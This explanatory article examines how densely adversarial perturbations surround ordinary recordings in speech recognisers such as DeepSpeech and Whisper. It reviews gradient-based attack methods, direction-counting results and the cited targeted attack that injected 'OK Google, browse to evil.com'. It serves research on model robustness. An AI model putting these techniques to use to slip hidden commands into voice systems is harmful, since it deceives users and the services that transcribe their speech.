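# How densely adversarial inputs surround ordinary speech in the input space of speech recognition models

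## How speech recognisers turn sound into text, and how small changes mislead them

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, captioning tools and call-transcription services depend on it. Most current systems use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants developers fit to large collections of speech.

A faint, specially computed signal added to a recording can make these networks write different words, while a person listening still hears the original ones. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this weakness. The added signal is called a perturbation, and the altered recording is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked an open recogniser called DeepSpeech. They chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each of 100 recordings, and found a perturbation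 that produced the exact wrong transcript in all 1,000 cases. Their result doesn't show how many such perturbations surround a recording, or how they lie in relation to one another. These geometric questions depend on how a recogniser represents sound.

### From samples to features

A five-second recording with 16,000 measurements of air pressure a second consists of 80,000 numbers, called samples. In the common 16-bit format, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The 80,000 samples define one point in a space of 80,000 dimensions, called the input space. A perturbation is also a list of 80,000 numbers, so it has a length and a direction, and adding it to the recording moves the point.

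A single sample carries almost no information about which speech sound is present, so recognisers first summarise short stretches of audio. Whisper, an open model introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), uses overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency in each window. Whisper then pools these energies into 80 bands on the mel scale, which roughly matches how human hearing spaces frequencies, and takes their logarithms. The five-second recording becomes about 500 frames of 80 numbers each.

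Whisper's features reduce the recording from 80,000 numbers to 40,000. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that feature extraction loses information, so different waveforms can yield the same or similar features. Because the features contain half as many numbers as the recording, small enough steps in at least about half of the independent directions around it leave the features unchanged.

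Other systems learn this stage from data. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues pass the raw samples through seven layers of learned sliding filters. Each output covers 400 samples, and there are about 49 outputs a second, or roughly 250 for the running example.

The next stage in both models is an encoder. It is a Transformer, a network that revises the description of each moment using all the others. Whisper's encoder also halves the number of time steps, from 500 to 250. Because every output can depend on the whole recording, a perturbation in the first second can change a word in the fourth.

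### From features to words

The encoder's output has about 250 time steps, while the sentence may have 60 letters. Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that the training data pair recordings with transcripts but do not show which moment belongs to which letter. Two solutions to this problem appear repeatedly in research on adversarial speech.

The older method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0 both use. At each time step, the network assigns a probability to every character and to an extra "blank" symbol. A path is one choice of symbol per time step. To turn a path into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, both "l l o – c k k" and "– l o c c – k" become "lock". The probability of a path is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a transcript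 is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that produce it. Training minimises the CTC loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct transcript's probability.

An example with two time steps shows the effect of summing over paths. Suppose that at each step the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has probability 0.6. The most likely single path is two blanks, with probability 0.36, and it collapses to an empty transcript. The other three paths all collapse to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Greedy decoding follows the most likely path and outputs nothing, while a decoder that sums over paths outputs "a". As the probability of "a" at each step rises from zero, the summing decoder switches from an empty transcript to "a" at about 0.29, and the greedy decoder switches at 0.5. The point at which a transcript changes therefore depends on the decoder as well as the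 network.

Whisper works differently. Its decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word: *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives the example of "enjoyed" as "enjoy" plus "ed". For each position the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token, given the encoded audio and the tokens already written. The probability of a transcript is the product of these:

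P(y₁ … y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

A beam search keeps a few promising partial transcripts and extends them, since trying every sequence is impossible. An early mistake becomes context for everything after it. The first token is also the hardest to control. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, could not reliably force chosen sentences on Whisper until they doubled that token's weight in their calculation.

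### Many transcripts, and many ways of being wrong

An image classifier with ten labels divides its input space into ten sets. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence, and 26 letters and a space allow more than 10⁷¹ strings of fifty characters. Most of these are gibberish, and some may not correspond to any recording. Each transcript that the model can produce has its own region of input space, made up of the recordings that yield it. The decision boundaries are the surfaces where these regions meet.

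An untargeted perturbation has to produce any transcript other than the correct one, so a single changed letter is enough. Carlini and Wagner consider such results of little use to an attacker, and give the example of "test sentence" being transcribed as "test sentense". A targeted perturbation has to produce a transcript chosen beforehand. Some targets are harder to reach than others, and Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) note in *The Faults in our ASRs* that turning LOCK into CLOCK may be easier than turning it into OPEN. Any count of adversarial directions (directions along which the transcript becomes wrong within the permitted size of perturbation) will depend heavily on whether the researcher accepts any error or requires a chosen transcript. An input that produces a misspelling may be very close to the original audio even when the nearest input that produces a chosen sentence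 is much further away.

The usual measure of damage is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says twelve words and the model gets two wrong, omits one and adds one, the WER is 4/12, or 33%. The WER can exceed 100% if the model writes a long string of invented words. Radford and colleagues caution that the WER also penalises harmless formatting differences, so they standardise the text before counting.

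### Computing a perturbation

Write x for the recording, y for its correct transcript, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The loss L measures how badly the model's output fits a given transcript. The untargeted problem is then

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the size limit. The size ‖δ‖ may be the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the largest change to any one sample. In the targeted problem, the attacker replaces y with the chosen transcript t and minimises the loss, usually with a penalty on size:

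minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The constant c sets how much quietness counts against success.

To solve either problem, the attacker needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The Fourier transform, the logarithms and the network are smooth enough to differentiate, so a computer can work backwards from the loss to calculate a slope for each of the 80,000 samples. Beam search is not smooth, so attackers optimise the loss and check the transcript only afterwards.

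The slopes are accurate only close to the current point, so the attacker takes a short step, recomputes them and steps again. In projected gradient descent (PGD), whenever a step takes the perturbation past the size limit, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Olivier and Raj used 200 such steps to cause untargeted errors, which took about two minutes per sentence on Whisper's medium-sized model. To make the model output a sentence they had chosen, they used up to 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes. In these targeted attacks, they began with a loose limit and cut it by 30% each time the target sentence appeared, up to eight times.

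A perturbation found in this way gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner noticed that minimising the CTC loss kept strengthening letters that the model already transcribed as they wanted. They switched to a loss that stops rewarding further increases once a letter scores above the alternatives. This cut the average perturbation by more than half on the same model, though the new perturbations were guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding. Because the result depends on the search method, a failed search is weak evidence that a region contains no adversarial examples.

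Researchers usually report size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

At 40 dB the ratio of lengths is 10^(40/20), or 100, so if a typical speech sample has a size of 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, a typical perturbation sample has a size of 20. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, which gives negative figures such as −31 dB (a ratio of about 1 to 35). These figures do not convert directly into SNR. Chen and colleagues point out that SNR does not measure what people notice, because louder sounds can mask quieter ones near them.

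Olivier and Raj ran the untargeted attack on 75 recordings of read English and compared it with white noise as strong as the speech itself (0 dB). They measured word error rates for the multilingual Whisper models.

| Whisper model | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Computed perturbation, 40 dB | Computed perturbation, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
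| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

The two middle columns show that the noise and the computed perturbation do similar damage to most of the models, even though the noise has a hundred times the amplitude. Adversarial inputs are therefore not dense in the sense that a small random change will probably mislead the model.

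Larger models make fewer errors under both white noise and computed perturbations, but the largest still gets about a third of the words wrong at 40 dB. More recent tests give broadly similar results. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the error rate of Whisper's small model from 4.75% to 61.06%.

In the targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper models transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Between 53% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The sample is small, and the reported noise levels are not quite consistent, since Olivier and Raj count only successes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB but report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models.

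### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes full, or white-box, access to the model. The attacker has the network's constants and can compute exact gradients, as anyone can with an open model such as Whisper. Commercial services usually allow only black-box access, where the attacker submits a recording and gets back a transcript, sometimes with probabilities. Abdullah and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows only some components of the system.

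An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities but not its gradient can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching how the probabilities change. Doing this one sample at a time would take about 80,000 queries for each step on the five-second recording. Practical attacks use estimates that need fewer queries, but Abdullah and colleagues note that services often charge for each query and that a large number may alert the defender. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. The attacker's level of access limits which adversarial inputs they can find, but it does not change where the model's boundaries are.

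### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that, for almost every recording, small changes in many mutually perpendicular directions make the transcript wrong, and that many of these directions remain when the change must be inaudible or must survive being played in a room. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance to the decision boundary along up to 50 such directions for image classifiers, but no count for a speech recogniser appears to have been published, so the argument about speech rests on indirect evidence.

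One view is that misleading inputs fill broad, connected regions close to every recording, and that the same is true of images. Another is that the boundaries of speech recognisers are so irregular that misleading inputs occupy narrow pockets. If so, a long search can find these inputs, but a slight disturbance can stop them from misleading the model. The third view is that natural speech takes up only a thin part of the input space, and that misleading inputs lie just outside it, where the model had no training examples.

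## The view that misleading inputs fill broad regions near every recording

If misleading inputs fill broad, connected regions, an attacker can reach them by altering a recording in any of many directions. Most of the direct evidence for such regions comes from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers often call adversarial examples "dense", but they use the word for three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

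### Three meanings of "dense"

A set is dense in a space if it has members arbitrarily close to every point. The rational numbers (fractions) are dense among the real numbers because every interval, however short, contains one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that adversarial examples for image classifiers might be so improbable that test sets almost never contain them, yet dense "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies next to virtually every test case.

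Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier of positive and negative numbers that behaves in this way. It labels positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers as positive, and all other numbers as negative. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. But every positive irrational number has positive rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier labels all of these as negative. Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison does not explain why training would give a network such a strange rule.

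Misleading inputs can't lie arbitrarily close to every recording. A speech recogniser's scores change continuously with the recording, so if the correct transcript scores higher than every alternative by some margin, it still scores highest everywhere within a small enough distance. Digital audio sets another limit, since the smallest possible change to a 16-bit recording is one unit in one sample. The claim therefore has to specify a distance: almost every recording has an adversarial example within distance ε. Szegedy and colleagues have good evidence for this version in images, having found a misleading perturbation for every picture they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, the perturbations averaged about 0.65% of the range of pixel values.

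"Dense" can also mean that an adversarial region has many dimensions, but taken literally, this is true of almost any region. An adversarial example that fools the model by some margin is surrounded by a small ball of other adversarial examples, and in the running example of a five-second recording, even a tiny ball extends in all 80,000 dimensions. Researchers therefore count mutually perpendicular adversarial directions instead, which is more informative.

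Finally, "dense" can mean that adversarial examples take up a large share of the volume around an input. By this measure they are extremely sparse. Random noise tests this directly because it samples the surrounding volume without favoring any direction. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST collection until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero with about a sixteenth of the noise's amplitude.

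The corner of a room shows how a region can have many dimensions without being dense in either of the other senses. Two walls and the floor meet along three perpendicular edges. Suppose the original input sits in the corner, a flat sheet cuts across the corner at the same angle to all three edges, and everything beyond the sheet is adversarial. If the sheet's nearest point is one metre from the corner, each edge meets the sheet √3, or about 1.73, metres from the corner. Yet no adversarial example lies within a metre of the corner, and only about 12% of the volume of a ball of radius 1.73 metres around the corner is beyond the sheet. With 80,000 dimensions, there can be far more perpendicular directions, and the share of the volume can be far smaller.

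### How small changes add up

The best-known argument for broad regions, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), starts with a single network unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the output increases most when the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the output then changes by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε.

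For a recording of 80,000 samples and weights of size 0.01, changing every sample by one unit, with signs chosen to match the weights, moves the output by 800. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by only 0.01 × √80,000, or about 2.8. The matched perturbation has about 283 times the effect of the random one at the same loudness.

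Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep neural networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and takes one straight step. On MNIST, a step that changed each pixel by a quarter of its range caused errors on 99.9% of images for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. A straight step would be unlikely to succeed so often if the loss curved sharply along the way. They also trained the network on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and it still misclassified at least 86% of the computed examples, presumably because the noise so rarely pointed in a harmful direction.

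Tanay and Griffin did not accept that a large number of dimensions explains the weakness. They pointed out that the change in a unit's output grows with the number of inputs, but so does the output itself, so the ratio between them stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in 28 × 28 pixel MNIST images, and again in the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. The enlarged images have more than 50 times as many pixels, but fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel (0.16) in both cases.

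They also invented two classes of picture for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its answer is to turn the black half grey and then white, a change anyone can see.

These objections are sound, but they do not refute all of the linear argument. Recording a sentence at 48,000 samples a second instead of 16,000 triples the number of dimensions but gives an attacker no obvious advantage. High dimension alone does not make a model vulnerable, and Tanay and Griffin attribute the vulnerability to decision boundaries that tilt towards the data. Still, wherever the loss is close to linear, the effects of computed changes add up while those of random changes cancel. The number of directions that work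 then depends on how far the permitted perturbation size exceeds the smallest size that succeeds.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out this number. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original input, γ for the rise in loss that makes the output wrong, and ε for the greatest permitted length. If the loss is linear over this distance, a perturbation r raises it by g·r, which is the length of r multiplied by the component of g in the direction of r. As long as at least one perturbation succeeds, the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that have length ε and raise the loss by at least γ is

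k = min(d, ⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋),

where d is the number of dimensions and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Pythagoras's theorem limits k, the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that can succeed. The squares of g's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². For a perturbation to succeed, g's component along its direction must be at least γ/ε, so k × (γ/ε)² cannot exceed ‖g‖², and k cannot exceed (ε‖g‖/γ)².

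This number is attainable because we can choose k perpendicular axes that all make the same angle with g, just as the three edges of the room make the same angle with the shortest line from the corner to the sheet. The component of g along each axis is then ‖g‖/√k, so a step of length ε along any of them raises the loss by ε‖g‖/√k. This increase is at least γ whenever k is no greater than (ε‖g‖/γ)².

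In the published paper, Tramèr and colleagues mistakenly print the fraction upside down when they apply their result. They repeat the error in the next sentence, saying that the number of directions rises with γ and falls with ε. Their proof supports the formula above, in which a larger permitted size allows more directions.

The formula is easier to use in terms of distance. The smallest successful perturbation points straight along the gradient and has length γ/‖g‖. So the number of directions is the square of the ratio between the permitted amplitude and the smallest successful amplitude. If the permitted size is 20 dB above the smallest successful perturbation, the ratio is 10 and there are 100 directions. Each further 10 dB multiplies the number by ten. For the five-second recording, a linear loss would give these values:

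| Permitted size above the smallest successful perturbation | Amplitude ratio | Perpendicular directions | Share of the 80,000 dimensions | Chance that a random direction works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 3.2 | 10 | 0.0125% | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ |
| 20 dB | 10 | 100 | 0.125% | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| 30 dB | 32 | 1,000 | 1.25% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 40 dB | 100 | 10,000 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 49 dB | 283 | 80,000 | 100% | 16% |

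The last column follows from the geometry of high dimensions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with typically only 1/√80,000, or 1/283, of its length along the gradient. Random noise therefore needs about 283 times the smallest successful amplitude, which is 49 dB more. Even then, only about one random direction in six succeeds, because half of them lower the loss and many of the rest don't raise it enough. A model can therefore have a thousand mutually perpendicular adversarial directions around a recording and still almost never be fooled by random noise of the same loudness.

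Olivier and Raj's measurements on Whisper roughly fit this view. White noise had to be about 40 dB stronger than a computed perturbation to do similar damage. But noise as loud as the speech also drowns it out for human listeners, for reasons unrelated to the linear formula, so the rough agreement is only weak evidence for the view.

The count indicates how wide the adversarial region is, but not how many different mechanisms can mislead the model. In the 20 dB example, each of the 100 perturbations contains the smallest successful perturbation, which makes up a tenth of its amplitude. The rest has no effect on the loss, and it cancels out when all 100 are averaged, leaving exactly the smallest successful perturbation. A hundred perpendicular directions can therefore depend on a single weakness in the model.

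The width of these regions still matters because it lets an attacker reshape a perturbation to meet other requirements, for example by moving energy out of frequencies that people hear well.

### Counts on image classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tried their method on a small network that recognises MNIST digits. With perturbations limited to a length of 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular misleading directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. They then drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by each image's directions. 99% of these also misled the network, which would not happen if misleading inputs lay in isolated pockets. For a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, they found 15 directions on average, and 80% of the random perturbations misled it.

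Other search methods found far fewer directions. One test used smoother units in the network to account for the curvature of the loss. The best perturbation was almost exactly the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to it did not mislead the network. Another search stayed within the region around each image where the network is exactly linear and found between two and three directions on average. These results suggest that most of the 44 directions rely on the same gradient, as the formula implies.

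DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps, represents each app as a list of yes-or-no features, so the researchers needed a different method. They divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups had no features in common, the changes were perpendicular to each other. On average, the researchers found 42 groups that each misled the malware detector, while flipping ten features at random did not raise its error rate.

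The figure of 44 warrants caution. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary for a closely related network. With that distance, the formula gives (5/1.64)², or about nine directions. Some of the difference may come from averaging, since a few very vulnerable images raise the mean. More of it may come from how the researchers handled pixel limits. A pixel can't be darker than black or lighter than white, so they cut off values beyond these limits, which changes a perturbation's direction.

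Paiton and colleagues checked the effect on 100 MNIST images and found that, after this step, no pair of directions was exactly perpendicular. The problem should be much smaller for speech, because most audio samples are close to the middle of their range, whereas most MNIST pixels are already at or near a limit.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) repeated the count on Inception v3, a much larger network for classifying photographs. They limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change, and proved that the average rise in loss again falls with the square root of the number of directions. They searched for up to 100 directions around each of 500 correctly classified images and found more than 50 for 30% of the images. They tried limits of 4, 10 and 16 brightness levels but don't specify which one this figure refers to. The search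 found 50 or fewer directions for the other 70% of images, so the result doesn't support the claim that such wide regions surround almost every input.

A search that follows the gradient can also miss directions that exist. In the same experiment, the researchers tested a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples. At the two larger limits, they found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the images, and 90 or more directions for most of the rest. The zeros did not mean that the model was safe, because the loss curved sharply right next to each image and made the gradient there a poor guide. When the researchers took a small random step before computing the gradient, the model's error rate under attack rose from 27% to 65%.

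Paiton and colleagues avoided this dependence on one gradient by searching for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They kept every pixel within its limits during the search, so they did not have to cut values off afterwards. They ran the search on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and capped it at 50 directions, which it reached for every image.

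The distance to the boundary grew smoothly from one direction to the next, mostly over the first few. With perturbations of length 0.25, the nearest direction lowered one network's accuracy from 95% to 2%, and the tenth lowered it to 10%. At length 0.5, each of the ten nearest directions lowered it to zero, so every test image had at least ten perpendicular adversarial directions within that distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation of length 0.5 typically changes each by only about two brightness levels out of 255. The changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

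Finding fifty directions is stronger evidence than the earlier counts because it doesn't follow from the linear formula. If all the boundaries were flat, the search could exploit only nine gradients, one for each wrong class. After about nine steps, every remaining direction would run parallel to all the boundaries and never cross one, apart from small effects of the pixel limits. Fifty directions are possible only because the boundaries bend, and Paiton and colleagues measured bending at every boundary point they examined. At least for these images, the network can be fooled in more directions than its gradient at the original image indicates.

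They also examined the space between the directions they had found by measuring the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of those directions for each image. These distances increased smoothly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with misleading inputs lying in isolated pockets or thin spikes. But they left out boundary points that required impossible pixel values, which for the ordinary network could exclude up to 60% of the mixtures. In a minority of cases, the boundary was also much further away between two directions than along either of them.

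Training on adversarial examples made the boundaries flatter and moved them away from the images. At a length of 0.5, a network trained this way kept 65% accuracy along the nearest direction and 87% along the tenth. The training method made more difference than the network design.

The search chooses one direction at a time and may stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest, so its distances are upper bounds. Fifty directions are under 2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and nobody knows how the distances would change with more directions. On MNIST, the same search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. The number of directions evidently depends on the data, so a figure from photographs may not hold for speech.

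### Reaching any phrase from any recording

There is no published count of perpendicular adversarial directions for speech recognisers, but the timing of sounds in a recording gives a partial answer for untargeted errors. Perturbations to separate stretches of a recording are exactly perpendicular, like the separate groups of features in DREBIN. If a speaker says twelve words, and a quiet change during each word is enough to make the model transcribe that word wrongly, the recording has at least twelve perpendicular adversarial directions. Longer recordings have more. This reasoning doesn't extend to targeted errors, because each direction must then produce the whole chosen sentence.

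Carlini and Wagner provided the first strong evidence on targeted errors in 2018. By their account, the best earlier method for altering existing speech, Houdini, could only make a model transcribe phrases that sounded similar to the original. Its inventors had concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

Carlini and Wagner took their 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection. They made 1,000 attempts on DeepSpeech, all of which succeeded. In each attempt, they started with a loose limit on the perturbation's loudness and adjusted all the recording's samples together until DeepSpeech produced the chosen transcript. They then tightened the limit and continued until they could find no quieter solution. Each search could take up to 5,000 steps, and one perturbation took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card.

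On average the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below that of the speech, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. For 95% of the perturbations, the peak was between 15 and 45 dB below that of the speech, a range that runs from about a sixth of the speech's peak to less than a hundredth.

Further tests showed how the required loudness depends on the task:

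| Task for DeepSpeech | Peak of the perturbation relative to the original sound |
|---|---|
| Transcribe speech as nothing at all | below −45 dB |
| Transcribe speech as a chosen sentence | −31 dB on average |
| Transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence | −20 dB on average |
| Transcribe speech as 50 characters per second, the most the model can write | −18 dB on average |

Longer sentences were only slightly harder to produce. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation, so a target with fifty more characters needs less than twice the amplitude.

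These results make it likely that a vast number of adversarial regions lie close to each recording. Carlini and Wagner chose their targets at random and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate for targets of this kind would probably be below 0.3%. A small change to a recording therefore seems able to produce almost any sentence of ordinary length as the transcript, and each of those transcripts has its own region of input space.

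Carlini and Wagner computed one perturbation for each target, which establishes only a single point in each region. The region around that point could be broad, or it could be a narrow one that the search happened to find. They also did not report the angles between the ten perturbations for the same recording. These perturbations may have a lot in common, because each has to suppress the original words before it can introduce new ones, and the experiments with silence showed that suppressing words takes very little distortion.

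To measure such regions directly, a researcher would fix one recording, one target sentence and one size limit, find one successful perturbation, and then look for others perpendicular to all the earlier ones, as Paiton and colleagues did with images. Testing random mixtures of these perturbations would show whether they belong to one connected region. The experiment would take a lot of computation but would be feasible, since each search is similar to those that Carlini and Wagner ran a thousand times.

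Without this measurement, the linear formula can give an estimate, but only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole range. Under that assumption, if the permitted peak were 15 dB below the speech, a target that needs only −45 dB would leave 30 dB to spare, enough for 1,000 perpendicular directions. However, Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient, which misleads many image classifiers, was not enough to make DeepSpeech write a chosen sentence.

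## The view that speech boundaries are irregular and misleading inputs are narrow

The first reason to think that speech differs from images is that a single gradient step failed to produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linear calculations that turn sound into features and to DeepSpeech's recurrent network, which uses its result for each moment to calculate the next.

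Carlini and Wagner then measured the CTC loss for the target sentence along two straight lines from a recording. One line followed the single gradient step, and the other led to an adversarial example found earlier with repeated steps. Near the recording, the loss fell faster along the first line, but it soon levelled off. Along the second line, it kept falling until it dropped below about 10, where the model transcribed the recording as the target sentence. They call this "preliminary evidence" that speech differs from images. Their plot appears to cover only one recording.

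Because the loss levels off so soon, the gradient at the recording is a poor guide to the loss further out. Estimates from the linear formula, such as 1,000 directions for a chosen sentence, therefore have little support.

The contrast with images is weaker than it looks. Goodfellow and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success when they tested the single-step attack on images, whereas Carlini and Wagner required an exact sentence. When Carlini and Wagner accepted any wrong transcript, the single-step attack worked on speech too, although repeated steps needed less distortion. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harder task of producing an exact sentence, rather than from anything peculiar to sound.

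### What "narrow" means

Narrow regions are compatible with Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts. Suppose that the recordings that yield one chosen sentence fill a ball of radius ρ, whose centre lies at distance D from the original recording. A straight line from the recording hits the ball only if its angle θ to the line through the centre satisfies cos²θ ≥ 1 − (ρ/D)². For mutually perpendicular directions, the values of cos²θ add up to at most 1. The number of perpendicular directions that hit the ball is therefore at most

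k = ⌊1 / (1 − (ρ/D)²)⌋.

If the ball's radius equals the distance from the recording to the ball's nearest point, then ρ/D is ½ and only one direction hits the ball. For 100 directions to hit it, the radius must be about 200 times that distance. So a ball can extend in all 80,000 dimensions and still leave an attacker with only one adversarial direction. Real regions are not balls, but the example shows how every recording could have a separate small region nearby for each of a vast number of sentences.

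### Samples that belong to several frames

The way recognisers divide up sound gives some reason to expect regions of misleading inputs to be small. Version 0.9.3 of DeepSpeech uses frames of 512 samples and starts a new one every 320, so neighbouring frames share 192 samples. A change to a shared sample alters both frames, so an attacker who needs a different letter from each must find a change that suits both. The model also multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that falls towards zero at both ends, so a change near the edge of a frame has less effect than an equal change in the middle.

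Han, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested these effects in *Perturbation Analysis of the Vital Region in Speech Adversarial Example* by allowing an attack to change only certain samples in each frame. They paired 300 recordings of read English with 300 target sentences. Each time the model output the target, they cut the perturbation's amplitude to 80% and continued, for up to 500 steps. They treat the number of successful cuts as a measure of the "adversarial example space", but this number measures how quiet a perturbation can become, not how many directions a region extends in.

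| Samples the attack could change in DeepSpeech 0.9.3 | Share of all samples | Target sentence produced | Average SNR | Successful cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 96.3% | 25.1 dB | 12.6 |
| Unshared samples and some shared ones | 60% | 94.3% | 23.4 dB | 10.5 |
| Unshared samples only | 40% | 93.7% | 22.4 dB | 9.1 |
| Shared samples only | 60% | 88.7% | 18.1 dB | 7.7 |
| Some of the shared samples | 40% | 83.0% | 15.9 dB | 5.6 |

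The attack needed 6.5 dB less noise with unshared samples than with shared ones, using 40% of the samples in both cases. To check whether conflicting targets caused the difference, Han and colleagues tried to change one letter in each of ten other recordings, for example turning "think" into "thank". Neighbouring frames then had no competing targets, and the attack did better with shared samples in nine of the ten cases. The shared stretch is also longer, which helps, but the reversal fits their explanation.

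An older version, DeepSpeech 0.1.1, uses frames of 400 samples and starts a new one every 160, so every sample belongs to two or three frames. When Han and colleagues let the attack change only half of the samples, in the same part of every 160-sample step, it failed on all 300 recordings. It succeeded on 98% when it could change only a third of the samples, spaced further apart. Their suggestion that the window makes each of these spaced-out changes matter to only one frame cannot explain this result, because their own list of settings shows no window for this version.

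Whisper was an exception. Its frames have the same length and spacing as those of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, yet the attack succeeded on about 81% of recordings with half of the samples and on 73% with the spaced-out third. Han and colleagues suspect that this is because Whisper generates text word by word instead of assigning a symbol to each frame. They restrict their conclusion to models that decode frame by frame, so the evidence from overlapping frames is strongest for older designs.

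### A chosen sentence must come out right at every frame

DeepSpeech produces 50 outputs a second, or 250 for the five-second recording. To get a chosen sentence, an attacker has to make all 250 fit together, although CTC leaves some freedom about where each letter falls. One wrong output can be enough to cause an untargeted error. The region for a chosen sentence is therefore the intersection of many sets, while the region for any error is the union of the corresponding sets.

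Overlaps of many sets can be fragile. If a slight disturbance left each output correct with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the whole sentence would remain correct only about 8% of the time. Real outputs are not independent. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) notes that the phoneme (the smallest unit of sound in a language) that a recogniser detects in one frame also depends on the two adjacent frames. A change that corrects one output can therefore make a neighbouring output wrong.

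Zeng and colleagues also changed only one Kaldi setting, which controls how the open-source recogniser subsamples frames. Adversarial examples computed for the original setting no longer worked. Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples were similarly fragile. Adding random noise too weak to alter the transcripts of ordinary recordings stopped the recogniser from producing the target sentence.

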